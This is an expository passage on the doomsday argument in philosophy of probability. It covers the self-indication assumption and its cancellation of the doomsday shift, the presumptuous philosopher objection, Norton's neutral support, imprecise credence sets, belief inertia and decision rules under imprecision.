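The philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed in 1992 that the chance of existing at all offsets the doomsday shift. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković credit him with the idea, though they think his paper expressed it unclearly, and credit Kopf and colleagues with the first proof that the two effects cancel exactly. Bartha and Hitchcock seem to have found the result independently in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept that, given that you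 exist, existing now favours an early end, but add that existing at all favours a late one.

For the proof, write P₀(N) for the base prior and E₀ for the expected total, which is the sum of N × P₀(N) over all N. Self-indication and the 1/N rule then give:

P(N) = N × P₀(N) / E₀

P(N and rank r) = N × P₀(N) / E₀ × 1/N = P₀(N) / E₀

The factors of N cancel and E₀ is the same for every total, so once you know your rank r, your credences are the base prior with the totals below r removed. The doomsday argument was meant to correct this naive result.

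Kopf and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, the chance that it is on the short road is about 1%. You then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, which has a probability of 1/10 on the short road and 1/1,000 on the long one. Multiplying each road's initial probability by the probability of picking its seventh house gives 1/1,010 for both, so the roads are equally likely. This is because each road has exactly one seventh house.

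The result depends on how you pick the house. If you toss a coin to choose a road and then pick a house at random on that road, learning that it is the seventh makes the short road a hundred times as likely as the long one. People who accept the doomsday argument think birth rank is like this procedure, and the road example doesn't show that they are wrong.

They do agree that the two shifts cancel when populations of both sizes actually exist. Bostrom imagines that you know of a million civilisations with 200 billion people each and a million with 200 trillion each, and that humanity is one of them. Most people live in large civilisations, so being human favours a large total for humanity by a factor of 1,000. Being among the first 200 billion humans favours a small total by the same factor, so you return to your ordinary estimate of the risks. The doomsday shift therefore depends on your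 not knowing how common small and large civilisations are.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, by the physicist Ken Olum, objects that aliens too distant ever to affect us shouldn't change our prospects. Bostrom replies that they change your credence but not the physical risk, and that beliefs about distant places can reasonably influence beliefs about nearby ones. The reply is fair, but Olum can still object that the influence is too large.

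Kopf and colleagues also show that the cancellation doesn't need the 1/N rule. They let P(N and rank r) be P₀(N) multiplied by any function of r, whenever r is no larger than N. Learning that your rank is r then still returns the base prior without the totals below r. In the three-person example, starting with ranks gives a distribution of this form, with weights of 2, 3 and 6 for ranks 1, 2 and 3, which is why it also left the totals equally likely. They point out that even this condition is unrealistic. Someone who knows about nuclear weapons has reason to think that the population might not become much larger, so their position and the total are not independent.

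They do not claim to have refuted the doomsday argument, because the factor of 1/N is needed if your prior is already about histories that include you. But they think a theory that predicts how human histories go would be a theory of P₀.

### Dieks without self-indication

Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming that existence favours large populations. He argues that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already take into account that we live now, because we use them to predict events a certain time ahead of us. If you forgot the date, your credences should change drastically, then change back when you learned it again.

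In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, 5% is then the credence you should have in the smaller total once you know your rank, so it needs no further correction.

This is plausible for many of the estimates that people make. Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year is talking about future years and knows the current date. It is less clear for an estimate based on how long species usually last, which you could make without knowing the date. Dieks also has to explain why forgetting the date should make you so much more confident that humanity will be large. People who reject the self-indication assumption will find that conclusion no easier to accept than the assumption.

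### Does existing count as evidence?

Olum illustrates the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would give heads a probability of 50% before you learn this and 99% afterwards. Olum would give it 1% before and 50% afterwards. If God created both groups instead, all three would agree that before you see your room number you are probably in the large group, and that afterwards you are equally likely to be in either. So they disagree about whether to treat people who might have existed in the same way as people who do.

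Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers. In one version, she draws ten of them at random if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Finding yourself in a room is a hundred times as likely if the coin landed tails, and learning that your number is ten or lower brings your confidence in heads back to 50%. In the other version, she includes you whatever happens and draws the rest at random. Being in a room is no evidence about the coin, and learning that your number is ten or lower makes you 99% confident of heads.

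Olum thinks God's coin toss is like the random draw, because everybody in the rooms can reason in the same way. In the version that guarantees you a place, at most nine other people could have the same guarantee, so most of the thousand would have to reason differently. This is a good argument against thinking that your own existence was guaranteed, but Bostrom's rule doesn't require that guarantee. Under his rule, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group came to exist, and everyone in the rooms can do the same.

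Olum also considers what happens as the number of people created on heads gets smaller, while tails always produces ten billion. If heads produces nobody, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. Under self-indication, your credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as the number falls. Under Leslie and Bostrom's approach, it stays at 1/2 down to one person and then drops to zero. Bostrom accepts that your existence is evidence against hypotheses that make it unlikely that any observers would exist, but sees no reason to extend this principle.

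Leslie objected that being born is unlike getting a ticket in an ordinary lottery. The people hoping for lottery tickets, he points out, exist whether or not they get one, so someone who finds that they have a ticket can infer that the organisers probably issued many. We were never souls waiting for bodies, so we cannot draw the same inference from having been born.

Isaacs and colleagues offer a way to represent the evidence without souls. They add one further position to each world, which stands for your not being anybody in it, and give it some prior credence. Finding that you are somebody rules out this position in every world. But you then need credences for odd propositions such as "there is exactly one person, and it isn't me". They consider these credences mysterious, since no known chance could determine them.

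Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, replaces the souls with eggs. There are a vast number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, you have very strong evidence that they all did. Adelstein thinks this would be obvious if the occupants had spent a few seconds considering their prospects before hatching, and he doesn't see why those seconds should matter. He concludes that the eggs don't matter either. But the eggs play the same role as Leslie's souls, because your egg exists on both hypotheses and could have failed to hatch. Bostrom makes a similar comparison. If a messenger picked a possible person at random, checked whether they existed and reported that they did, the news would favour a large population, but you could never have received the news that you didn't exist.

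### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection concerns cases in which you don't know your rank, so nothing cancels the preference for large populations. In his example, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, and everything they know favours them equally. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher says it is unnecessary, since the second theory is already a trillion times as likely.

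This happens even when the chances are known. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a million people, and otherwise creates one. If you exist and know nothing else, then under self-indication you should be 99.9% confident that it created a million. Bostrom finds this wrong, because everything you observe is what you would expect if the machine had created only you.

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories are equally likely beforehand, but suggests that very large universes might deserve a lower prior. He gives the example of a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow. If you would refuse however much the stranger promised, your credence in the promise must fall at least as fast as the payment grows. Perhaps your prior credence in a theory should fall in the same way as the size of the universe it describes grows.

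Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists who prefer simple theories want fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe. They also describe a second pair of theories, which give the universe the same size but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers fill it, so a penalty on size makes no difference. The philosopher bets heavily on the denser theory and loses when the experiment favours the other one. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so its result only reduces the philosopher's odds in favour of the denser theory to a million to one, and the philosopher bets on it again.

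You could instead apply the penalty to the number of observers, using a prior proportional to 1/N on top of your other evidence. This would avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but it would also cancel the effect of self-indication in every other case. Learning that you have a low birth rank would then favour an early end, as it did without self-indication.

Adelstein thinks the philosopher is right and argues that the alternatives are worse. Suppose Adam doesn't know who he is, and gives equal credence to the first human having no descendants and having billions. If a voice then tells him that he is the first human, he should be almost certain that he will have no descendants, unless he accepts self-indication. Adelstein then supposes that God will create a partner for Adam, with whom he will have billions of descendants, unless twenty fair coins all land heads, which has a chance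 of about one in a million. If the alternative is a population of ten billion, the factor of 1/N makes Adam 99.99% confident that all twenty will land heads. With self-indication, his credence stays at one in a million.

Isaacs and colleagues describe a case like Schwarz's doomsday device, but with a known chance of one in a million that the device destroys humanity. If humanity would otherwise spread through the universe for a billion years, self-sampling implies that someone alive now should be nearly certain that the device will go off.

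When you know your rank, self-indication returns the base prior, so it never produces this result. Adelstein therefore distinguishes between past and future chances. Your existence can be evidence that an improbable past event led to a large population, just as a ruined city can be evidence of an improbable earthquake, but it shouldn't be evidence about coins that nobody has tossed yet. He also points out, as Neal did with the South Georgia case, that the 1/N rule alone can conflict with evidence about the past. If archaeologists found good evidence that quadrillions of people lived in prehistoric times, the rule would imply that their data were probably wrong.

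That is a fair comparison, but it doesn't remove the original difficulty. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, object to self-indication much as Brewer and colleagues objected to Neal's method. If the universe is finite but very large, self-indication would make you confident, without looking, that intelligent life evolves easily, probably so easily that the average galaxy has many inhabited solar systems. Isaacs and colleagues admit that they are unhappy with such results, but don't think their unhappiness should be decisive.

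Adelstein makes the milder suggestion that nobody should be certain of self-indication, given how many philosophers reject it, so even its supporters should take the physicists' experiment seriously. If you are 10% confident that self-indication is wrong, you should be at least a few per cent confident in the theory with fewer observers. This makes the philosopher less presumptuous, but only by reducing confidence in the rule that was supposed to justify the conclusion.

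### When the totals have no limit

Dorr and Arntzenius point out that the chance that you exist can't grow in proportion to N indefinitely. If it were one in a trillion given a single person, it would reach 1 given a trillion people and couldn't double if the total doubled again. If the total has a ceiling M, you can set the chance to N/M, but without a ceiling no constant of proportionality works. They think it is better to keep your existence certain and build the preference for large populations into the prior over totals. That prior would no longer follow known chances, since you would have to be 99% confident, before learning anything else, that God's fair coin landed tails.

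The proof of the cancellation also requires the expected total, E₀, to be finite. Suppose your base prior is 1/2 for two people, 1/4 for four, 1/8 for eight, and so on. These credences add up to 1, but each total multiplied by its credence is also 1, so the expected total is infinite. Self-indication then gives every total on the list the same weight, as in the infinite lottery. In the earlier model of steady growth that ends in a disaster, the expected total is finite only if the yearly risk of extinction is greater than the yearly growth rate.

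The problem disappears when you learn your rank. If you are number 1, the credences go back to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A supporter of self-indication can therefore still use such a base prior to forecast the total, but can't use ordinary probabilities to consistently describe the state of ignorance that came before. Bartha and Hitchcock suggest that more complicated cases call for non-standard probabilities in place of countably additive ones. Dieks has less need of such a description or of non-standard probabilities, since he starts from what we believe when we know the date.

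If the base prior is uniform and the total has no upper limit, learning your rank r leaves every total from r upwards with the same weight. The posterior is therefore improper and gives no forecast of the total.

Bostrom raises a related objection about infinite populations. Self-indication makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers rather than finitely many, however small the prior of the infinite hypothesis. He thinks the number of observers is a question for cosmologists, and that nobody can answer it just from the fact that they exist. Adelstein accepts the result, and even the further conclusion that every possible person exists. He replies that several views of reality already imply this, including David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours. The conclusion therefore has precedents, but most people would want some evidence for one of those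 views before accepting the conclusion.

### Three forecasts from the same rank

The table compares forecasts from a log-uniform prior, a uniform prior and equal credence in all the pairs. The forecasts assume the 1/N rule, a rank of r = 100 billion and, except in the last row, a ceiling of 100 trillion.

| | Log-uniform prior | Uniform prior | Equal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in N before you learn your rank | proportional to 1/N | the same for every N | proportional to N |
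| Credence in N afterwards | proportional to 1/N² | proportional to 1/N | the same for every N |
| Credence that N is at most 2r | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Credence that N is at most 20r | 95% | 43% | 2% |
| Median of N | 200 billion | 3.2 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Credence that N is at most 20r, with a ceiling of 10²⁰ | 95% | 14% | 0.000002% |

You could describe all three as indifference, whether over factors of ten, totals or pairs. The forecast from treating all pairs as equally likely depends even more on the ceiling than the one from a uniform prior over totals, and its median is always about half the ceiling. At 130 million births a year, reaching the median of 50 trillion would take about 380,000 years, but that figure comes from the choice of ceiling rather than anything about humanity.

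Adjacent columns differ by a factor of N, the same factor as in self-indication. Counting your existence as evidence therefore moves you one column to the right, so it matters whether you are ignorant about histories in general or about the history you are in.

Data on Broadway shows illustrate the same ambiguity in a case where the correction for existing is uncontroversial, since longer runs are more likely to be under way when you look. Olum collected the running times of shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Apart from a few very long runs, the number of shows with running time T fell roughly as T^−1.7 once T passed a peak at 50 to 100 days. This is close to the 1/T² that, with the correction, reproduces Gott's forecasts, which explains why those forecasts did well on plays. They do worse on new shows. Gott's rule gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing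 within the next 156 days, while the figure from Olum's data is 78%.

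## Ignorance without a single probability distribution

The log-uniform prior, the uniform prior and equal credence in the pairs give very different forecasts, though all three are supposed to describe someone who knows nothing about the total. Some philosophers conclude that no single probability distribution can describe such a person.

### Having no evidence and having evidence against

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) compares two claims about Shakespeare. One is that *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If you think there are 20,000 equally plausible lengths, the principle of indifference gives this claim a credence of 1/20,000. The other is that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film based on the play. Your credence in that should also be tiny. But only the second claim would astonish you if it turned out to be true, because you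 have strong evidence against it and no evidence about the exact word count.

Norton says that evidence gives a proposition neutral support when it favours neither the proposition nor its negation. He argues that probabilities can't represent this. Your credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, so a low credence in one means a high credence in the other. If you are 1/20,000 confident that a play has 16,633 words, you are 99.995% confident that it doesn't, as you might be if you had good evidence against that number.

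A defender of probabilities can reply that low probability isn't enough to make something surprising. Every exact length was equally improbable, and one of them had to be right. So the example doesn't show that 1/20,000 is the wrong credence.

Norton's objection is more persuasive when many possibilities are combined. He discusses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why anything exists. Only one possible world contains nothing, but infinitely many contain something. If all of them are equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Van Inwagen was unhappy with this argument but couldn't find the mistake. Norton thinks the mistake is to add up many possibilities about which you know nothing and treat the sum as strong support. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over totals up to 100 trillion does the same when they become 90% confident that more than 10 trillion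 people will ever live.

### Norton's conditions

Norton proposes two conditions that neutral support should satisfy. One is that it should not depend on how a quantity is described. Suppose you know nothing about N, so your evidence equally supports a total of up to 1 trillion, between 1 and 2 trillion, and between 2 and 3 trillion. If you measure N in trillions and take its square root, you know nothing about that number either, so your evidence should equally support a square root of up to 1 and one between 1 and 2. These correspond to totals of up to 1 trillion and between 1 and 4 trillion. Your evidence therefore supports "between 1 and 2 trillion" exactly as well as "between 1 and 4 trillion", although the second range includes the first.

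The other condition is that a proposition and its negation should have the same support. Norton (2008) illustrates this in *Ignorance and Indifference* with a coded message. In one code book, the number 6 means "sea", and in the other it means "not sea". If you know nothing about the subject of the message, finding out that you had the wrong book shouldn't change how strongly you believe what the number 6 means.

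Norton also assumes that a claim never has less support than another claim that implies it. So "N is at most 2 trillion" has at least as much support as "N is at most 1 trillion", and "N is more than 1 trillion" has at least as much as "N is more than 2 trillion". Since each claim has the same support as its negation, all four claims must have equal support. By the same reasoning, every proposition that your evidence neither proves nor rules out has the same value, which Norton calls I.

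No probability function can do this if there are more than two possibilities. If you know only that one, two or three people will ever live, the negation condition gives each total a credence of 1/2, so the three credences add up to 3/2 instead of 1. If you instead require "one or two" to have the same credence as "one", the credence in "two" must be zero. By the same reasoning so must the others, and the credences add up to 0.

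Norton's 2008 paper gives a version in which the two descriptions have exactly the same form, which avoids the objection that a total and its square root aren't equally natural descriptions. Suppose you know only that a number x lies between 0 and 1. You know exactly as much about 1 − x, and about 1 − √(2x − x²), which also lies between 0 and 1 and gives x back when you apply the same formula to it. If you should have the same credences about all three numbers, you should be as confident that x is below 0.5 as that it is above 0.5, and also as confident that it is below 0.5 as that it is above 0.134. This leaves no credence for values between 0.134 and 0.5. You can repeat the calculation from any starting point, so you can't have any credence anywhere between 0 and 1.

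This shows that the descriptions are symmetrical if x is just a number, but somebody who knows what x measures may have a reason to prefer one. If x is the fraction of all people born before you, then 1 − x is the fraction born after you, while the more complicated formula doesn't count anything. Norton's conditions therefore describe somebody more ignorant than a person who knows that the possibilities are people.

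### The doomsday shift as an effect of adding up to one

Norton argues that the doomsday argument gets its result from additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of incompatible possibilities add up. He discusses the duration of a process, but the reasoning is the same for birth ranks. The 1/N rule is meant to express only that no rank is favoured over another. You could express this by giving every rank the same value, whatever the total number of people. But additivity requires the values for N ranks to add up to 1, so each must be 1/N, which is larger when N is smaller. Learning your rank then counts in favour of smaller totals.

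Norton's simplest alternative starts with neutral support for every total. You then learn that at least r people will live. He adds the rule that if two hypotheses have neutral support and both imply the evidence, they still have equal support afterwards. Totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion both imply that at least 100 billion people will live, so learning this leaves them equally supported.

This version uses your rank only to rule out smaller totals, as the naive method does. The dispute is over whether you can learn anything more from your rank, so the result can't settle it.

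Norton's fuller version uses the exact time t that has passed. The 1/N rule requires you to know which clock to use, meaning the scale on which your position is evenly spread, such as years, births or moments of experience. Norton assumes that there is a right clock but that you have no idea which it is, so your conclusions should be the same whichever clock you use. For any two finite future periods, there is a clock that agrees with yours today but gives the first period the dates that yours gives the second. All finite future periods must therefore have equal support for containing the end, so you would have as much support for humanity ending in the next ten years as in the next ten million.

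That conclusion follows only if you are neutral between all possible clocks, including one that counts the next million years as one second. Someone unsure whether to count births or years can ignore such clocks. The range of forecasts is then wide, as it was for Gott's rule on different scales, but limited.

### What the urn shows about additivity

The chances of drawing ball 7 from Bostrom's two urns, one in ten and one in a million, also differ only because the chances for all the balls in an urn must add up to 1. But the difference is real evidence, because if you repeated the whole experiment many times, nearly all the draws of ball 7 would come from the small urn. So the factor of 1/N can come from additivity without being spurious.

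Norton agrees that probabilities are appropriate when something in the world justifies them. In his example, the ace of hearts has a probability of 1/52 only if someone shuffles the deck and deals a card. He objects to the 1/N rule because no similar random process assigned the birth ranks.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the ball was drawn at random. Suppose a stranger takes a ball out of the urn and shows you number 7. You think there is a one in ten chance that the stranger always picks number 7, and that otherwise the draw is random. The probability of seeing ball 7 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.19 if the urn is small, and just over 0.1 if it is large. The evidence favours the small urn by a factor of only 1.9, instead of the 100,000 you would get if you were certain the draw was random.

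But Norton's requirement is too strict if it rules out every credence that doesn't come from a random process. In Bostrom's dungeon, 90 of the 100 cells are blue, and the prisoners weren't randomly assigned to them. If a prisoner's evidence is neutral between the cells, Norton's logic gives "my cell is blue" the same support as "my cell is red". He accepts this kind of conclusion when he criticises Olum, who claims that you should expect to belong to a large civilisation if most people do. Norton thinks "I belong to a large civilisation" has no more support than the claim that you are any particular person. A prisoner who followed this logic would have no reason to prefer a bet on blue to the same bet on red, although 90 prisoners would win by betting on blue.

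Norton could say that prisoners who know the number of cells aren't completely ignorant, because cells are the obvious things to count. But a defender of the 1/N rule can say the same about people.

He also allows that facts about betting can justify probabilities. A bettor at a racetrack has good reason to follow the rules of probability if the bookmaker will exploit any inconsistent odds. In the earlier argument for the 1/N rule, such a bookmaker trades with all N people, but nobody is in that situation because no bookmaker could trade with everyone in history.

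### Learning and deciding from neutral support

Norton's rule for learning removes one defect of ordinary priors. Suppose a quantity has infinitely many possible values, and you know nothing about which is correct. Your credences have to shrink eventually if they are to add up to 1, so you might give the 135th value 0.00095 and the 136th 0.00005. If you then learn that the correct value is one of these two, your credences become 95% and 5%, only because of an arbitrary choice you made at the start. Under Norton's rule, the two values have equal support both before and after you learn this.

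But Norton's rule covers only evidence that both hypotheses imply. Suppose an urn holds either ten balls or a million, numbered from 1, and you don't know how the number of balls was chosen. You draw a ball at random and put it back, 20 times, and never draw a number above 10. This result is 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable if the urn is small, so you should be certain that it is. Norton's rule doesn't apply here because only the small urn guarantees the result. If you kept the support equal until you had refuted one of the hypotheses, you would never learn that the urn was small.

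Norton says that he has no complete logic for combining neutral support with ordinary evidence, and that the state of ignorance he describes does not lend itself to Bayesian updating. He still thinks this state is the right starting point for some problems, such as inferences about physical systems whose laws allow several futures without assigning them probabilities.

Neutral support also gives little help with decisions, as Eva complained in the case of the cubes. You would have no reason to prefer a ticket that pays if N is at most 2,000 trillion over one that pays if N is at most 2 trillion. Equal support reflects your ignorance of the total but leaves out the fact that the wider range can't be less likely.

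### A set of priors

You can avoid arbitrary precision without giving up probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident you should be that the average surface temperature of the Earth will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If you say 0.75, you will struggle to explain why you didn't say 0.75001.

On the imprecise view, you represent your beliefs by a set of probability functions, as Weatherson did for Al and his duplicate. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, motivates this view with three urns of 100 marbles each. You know that half of the marbles in the first urn are black, so you should be exactly 1/2 confident of drawing a black one. You know only that the marbles in the second are black or white, and you know nothing about the colours in the third. Applying indifference to the third urn gives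 black a probability of 1/2 if the options are black and not-black, but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. With a set of functions, you can have an exact credence for the first urn and ranges for the other two.

The philosopher James Joyce compares such a set to a committee. Each member has ordinary credences and updates them by Bayes' theorem on the same evidence. You believe only what all the members agree on. For example, you are more confident that it will rain than that it will snow only if every member is.

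Norton objects that ignorance means having no opinion, not having every possible opinion at once. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the set of probability distributions represents one state of mind, which has only the features that all the distributions share. If they disagree about whether N, the total number of people, is more likely to be above or below a trillion, you have no opinion about that. This is a good reply, because no single distribution in the set is supposed to represent your opinion.

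Norton's second objection is that a set of probability functions doesn't stay the same when you exchange every proposition with its negation. Suppose one member of the set gives three possibilities credences of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Exchanging each with its negation gives 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, which add up to 2, so no member can assign these credences. Benétreau-Dupin asks only that, for each proposition and each member, another member give the proposition the credence that the first gives its negation. This can be a different member for each proposition. He sees no compelling reason for Norton's stronger condition.

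He can also partly meet the demand that "A or B" have no more support than A. Suppose a committee has three members, each of whom gives 0.9 to a different one of three possibilities and 0.05 to each of the other two. The credence in the first possibility ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and the credence in "the first or the second" ranges from 0.1 to 0.95. These ranges overlap, so if you prefer one claim to another only when its lowest credence is above the other's highest, you have no preference here. But every member is more confident in "the first or the second" than in the first alone, and you get Norton's result only by ignoring this agreement.

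### Does the set avoid a forecast?

Making credences imprecise doesn't by itself prevent the doomsday shift. Suppose you represent your uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. Their credences in H1, a total of 200 billion people, range from 1% to 99%, and the alternative is 200 trillion. If every distribution follows the 1/N rule, learning your rank multiplies each one's odds on H1 by 1,000. The range becomes 91% to 99.999%, so every distribution now strongly favors the smaller total, even though you began almost completely undecided.

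Benétreau-Dupin therefore uses an infinite set of priors for N, each proportional to 1/N^g for some g greater than 1, so that its sum is finite. He applies the 1/N rule with every prior, so the set expresses ignorance about the total but not about your rank. He states in the 2014 preprint of *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* and in his 2015 thesis, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, that the 95% bound on N grows without limit as g approaches 1, so the set as a whole gives no forecast.

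It doesn't grow without limit. Multiplying each prior by 1/N gives:

posterior ∝ 1/N^(g+1), for N of at least r

P(N is at most x, given rank r) = 1 − (r/x)^g

95% bound on N = r × 20^(1/g)

As g approaches 1, the bound approaches 20r, which is Gott's figure. The table treats N as continuous from 1 upwards.

| g | Median of N before you learn your rank | 95% bound on N afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
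| 2 | 2 | 4.5r |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 15.2r |
| 1.01 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 19.4r |
| 1.001 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 19.9r |

As g approaches 1, the priors become flatter, so their median grows without limit. But once you know your rank, only the relative weights of the totals from r upwards matter, and these hardly change. Without the 1/N factor, the bound would be r × 20^(1/(g−1)), which also grows without limit.

So every member is at least 95% confident that N is at most 20r, which is Gott's forecast, and most members expect an even smaller total. A member with g = 50 is 95% confident that N is at most 1.06r, a total that would be reached in about 47 years at 130 million births a year.

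Benétreau-Dupin's thesis also argues more generally that the priors in a sufficiently inclusive set won't give a common upper bound on N. That is correct if the set includes priors that extend to every scale. The simplest such set contains a uniform prior up to every possible ceiling M. For any number you choose, the priors with a high enough ceiling make it almost certain that N is larger, as the earlier calculations with ceilings showed. With r = 100 billion, a prior with a ceiling of 10¹⁴¹ leads to only a 1% probability that N is at most 2 trillion. You could also keep the 1/N^g priors and let each begin at a different minimum total. A prior that rules out totals below 10⁵⁰ will still rule them out after you learn that 100 billion people have already lived. The unlimited range of scales prevents a common forecast, rather than the number of priors, since Benétreau-Dupin's original set has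 infinitely many and still gives one.

The drawback is that you no longer have any useful opinion about the total, N. The table shows four members' credences that N is at most 2 trillion (20r).

| Member's ceiling | Credence before learning your rank | Credence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion | 100% | 100% |
| 100 trillion | 2% | 43% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.000002% | 14% |
| 10¹⁴¹ | almost 0 | 1% |

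Your credence that N is at most 2 trillion ranges from almost 0 to 1 both before and after you learn your rank. Learning your rank raises the probability in every distribution whose ceiling is above 2 trillion, but there are always distributions with ceilings so high that the probability is still almost 0.

### Belief inertia

Philosophers call this belief inertia, because the range of your credence stays the same whatever evidence you receive. Vallinder discusses Joyce's example of a coin of unknown bias. If your set contains every way of spreading credence over the possible biases, your credence in heads ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. If 900 of the first 1,000 tosses then land heads, some members of the set will assign about 90% to heads on the next toss. But another member started with the credences you might have after seeing a billion tosses, a tenth of them heads, and it still assigns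 about 10%. However many tosses you see, some members will barely change.

Joyce accepts this result for the coin, but Vallinder argues that it affects nearly all our beliefs. Joyce uses sets because he thinks you should include every credence function that fits your evidence, since leaving one out would mean claiming to know something you don't. But before you have any evidence, almost every function fits, so you would have to start with an enormous set, and very little that you later learned could narrow its ranges of credences.

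The inertia of the set of uniform priors blocks the doomsday argument, but it also makes it impossible to learn about the total from anything short of proof. Suppose astronomers observe something that is 1,000 times as probable if N is at most 2 trillion as it is if N is larger, such as signs of an approaching asteroid. Under the prior with a ceiling of 10¹⁴¹, the credence that N is at most 2 trillion rises from 1% to 91%. But under priors with far higher ceilings it remains close to 0, so your credence still ranges from almost 0 to almost 1.

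Benétreau-Dupin rejects the set of all probability functions because it contains dogmatic ones, which would need an unreasonable amount of evidence to shift. He credits this point to Rinard, who published a criticism of extreme imprecision in 2013. He prefers what statisticians call near-ignorance, which leaves the dogmatic functions out.

Evidence can narrow the range of credences in a set like this. Suppose an urn holds three balls, and one of them, the favourite, comes up half the time while each of the others comes up a quarter of the time. Three members of the set each give 0.9 to a different ball being the favourite and 0.05 to each of the others. After 40 draws, ball 1 has come up 20 times and the other two 10 times each. This result is 1,024 times as probable if ball 1 is the favourite as if either of the others is. Your credence that ball 1 is the favourite ranged from 5% to 90%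 before the draws, and now ranges from 98% to 99.99%. Norton's value I has no comparable way of changing.

But you need a reason for leaving members out of the set. If you allow only ceilings from 100 trillion to 10²⁰, learning your rank raises your credence that N is at most 2 trillion from a range of 0.000002% to 2% to a range of 14% to 43%. You can now learn from asteroids too, but both ends of the range depend on ceilings for which you have no evidence. Vallinder thinks that anyone who chooses a smaller set to avoid inertia has to admit that the choice is largely subjective, and so loses most of the advantage over somebody who chooses a single prior.

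Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, tries to solve the problem of belief inertia with rules that apply to the whole set instead of to each member separately. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences, and that sets do better than single distributions at learning while ignoring irrelevant differences in how you describe a problem. If so, the choice of members needn't be wholly arbitrary. But Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia could make your beliefs depend on whether you thought of a new possibility before or after you received some evidence.

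For the total number of people, the most promising way to narrow the set of probability distributions is to use evidence about actual dangers. Vallinder gives the example of his friend Jakob, who likes spicy food and has sometimes eaten a very hot curry with him. Vallinder isn't sure how likely Jakob is to have that curry tonight, but 0.1% is clearly too low and 90% too high. We can similarly rule out some extreme opinions about human extinction. But the remaining range is based on what we know about the risks, so it no longer represents ignorance.

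### Choosing what to do

A set of priors doesn't determine your decisions until you add a rule for cases in which the priors favour different choices. Suppose your credence that N is at most 2 trillion ranges from almost 0 to 1, and somebody offers to buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if it is. At almost any price below £1, the set alone doesn't determine whether you should buy, sell or do neither.

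If you judge each option by its worst expected value, you will refuse every trade, however good the price. You won't buy a ticket even for 1p, because it is almost certainly worthless under some members of the set. You also won't sell one for 99p, because it is certain to pay under others.

If you judge each option by its highest expected value under any distribution in the set, you will buy a ticket for 99p and, if later offered 1p for it, sell, losing 98p whatever happens to humanity. Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility lets you choose any option that is best under at least one distribution, so it permits each of these trades but doesn't require them. If you considered both offers together, you would reject the pair, because making both trades is worse than making neither under every distribution. You can therefore avoid the loss only by keeping track of your earlier decisions.

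Joyce's rule is that you must prefer one option to another if every member of the set ranks it higher. This still lets you choose between nested ranges. Every member gives a ticket that pays £1 if N is at most 4 trillion at least as high an expected value as one that pays £1 only if N is at most 2 trillion, and many give it a higher one. Interval dominance, the rule that Benétreau-Dupin uses to satisfy Norton, requires the lowest expected value of one option to be above the highest expected value of the other. Since the expected values of both tickets range from almost nothing to £1, you would have no preference between them. Benétreau-Dupin concedes that this rule is often too demanding.

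In an earlier thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley compares several such rules and reaches largely negative conclusions, because decisions under severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult. A narrower set of distributions makes them less difficult. If you allow only ceilings from 100 trillion to 10²⁰, buying the ticket for less than 14p and selling it for more than 43p are favourable under every distribution in the set. Between those prices, whether a trade is favourable depends on the distribution, and you can reasonably decline to trade.
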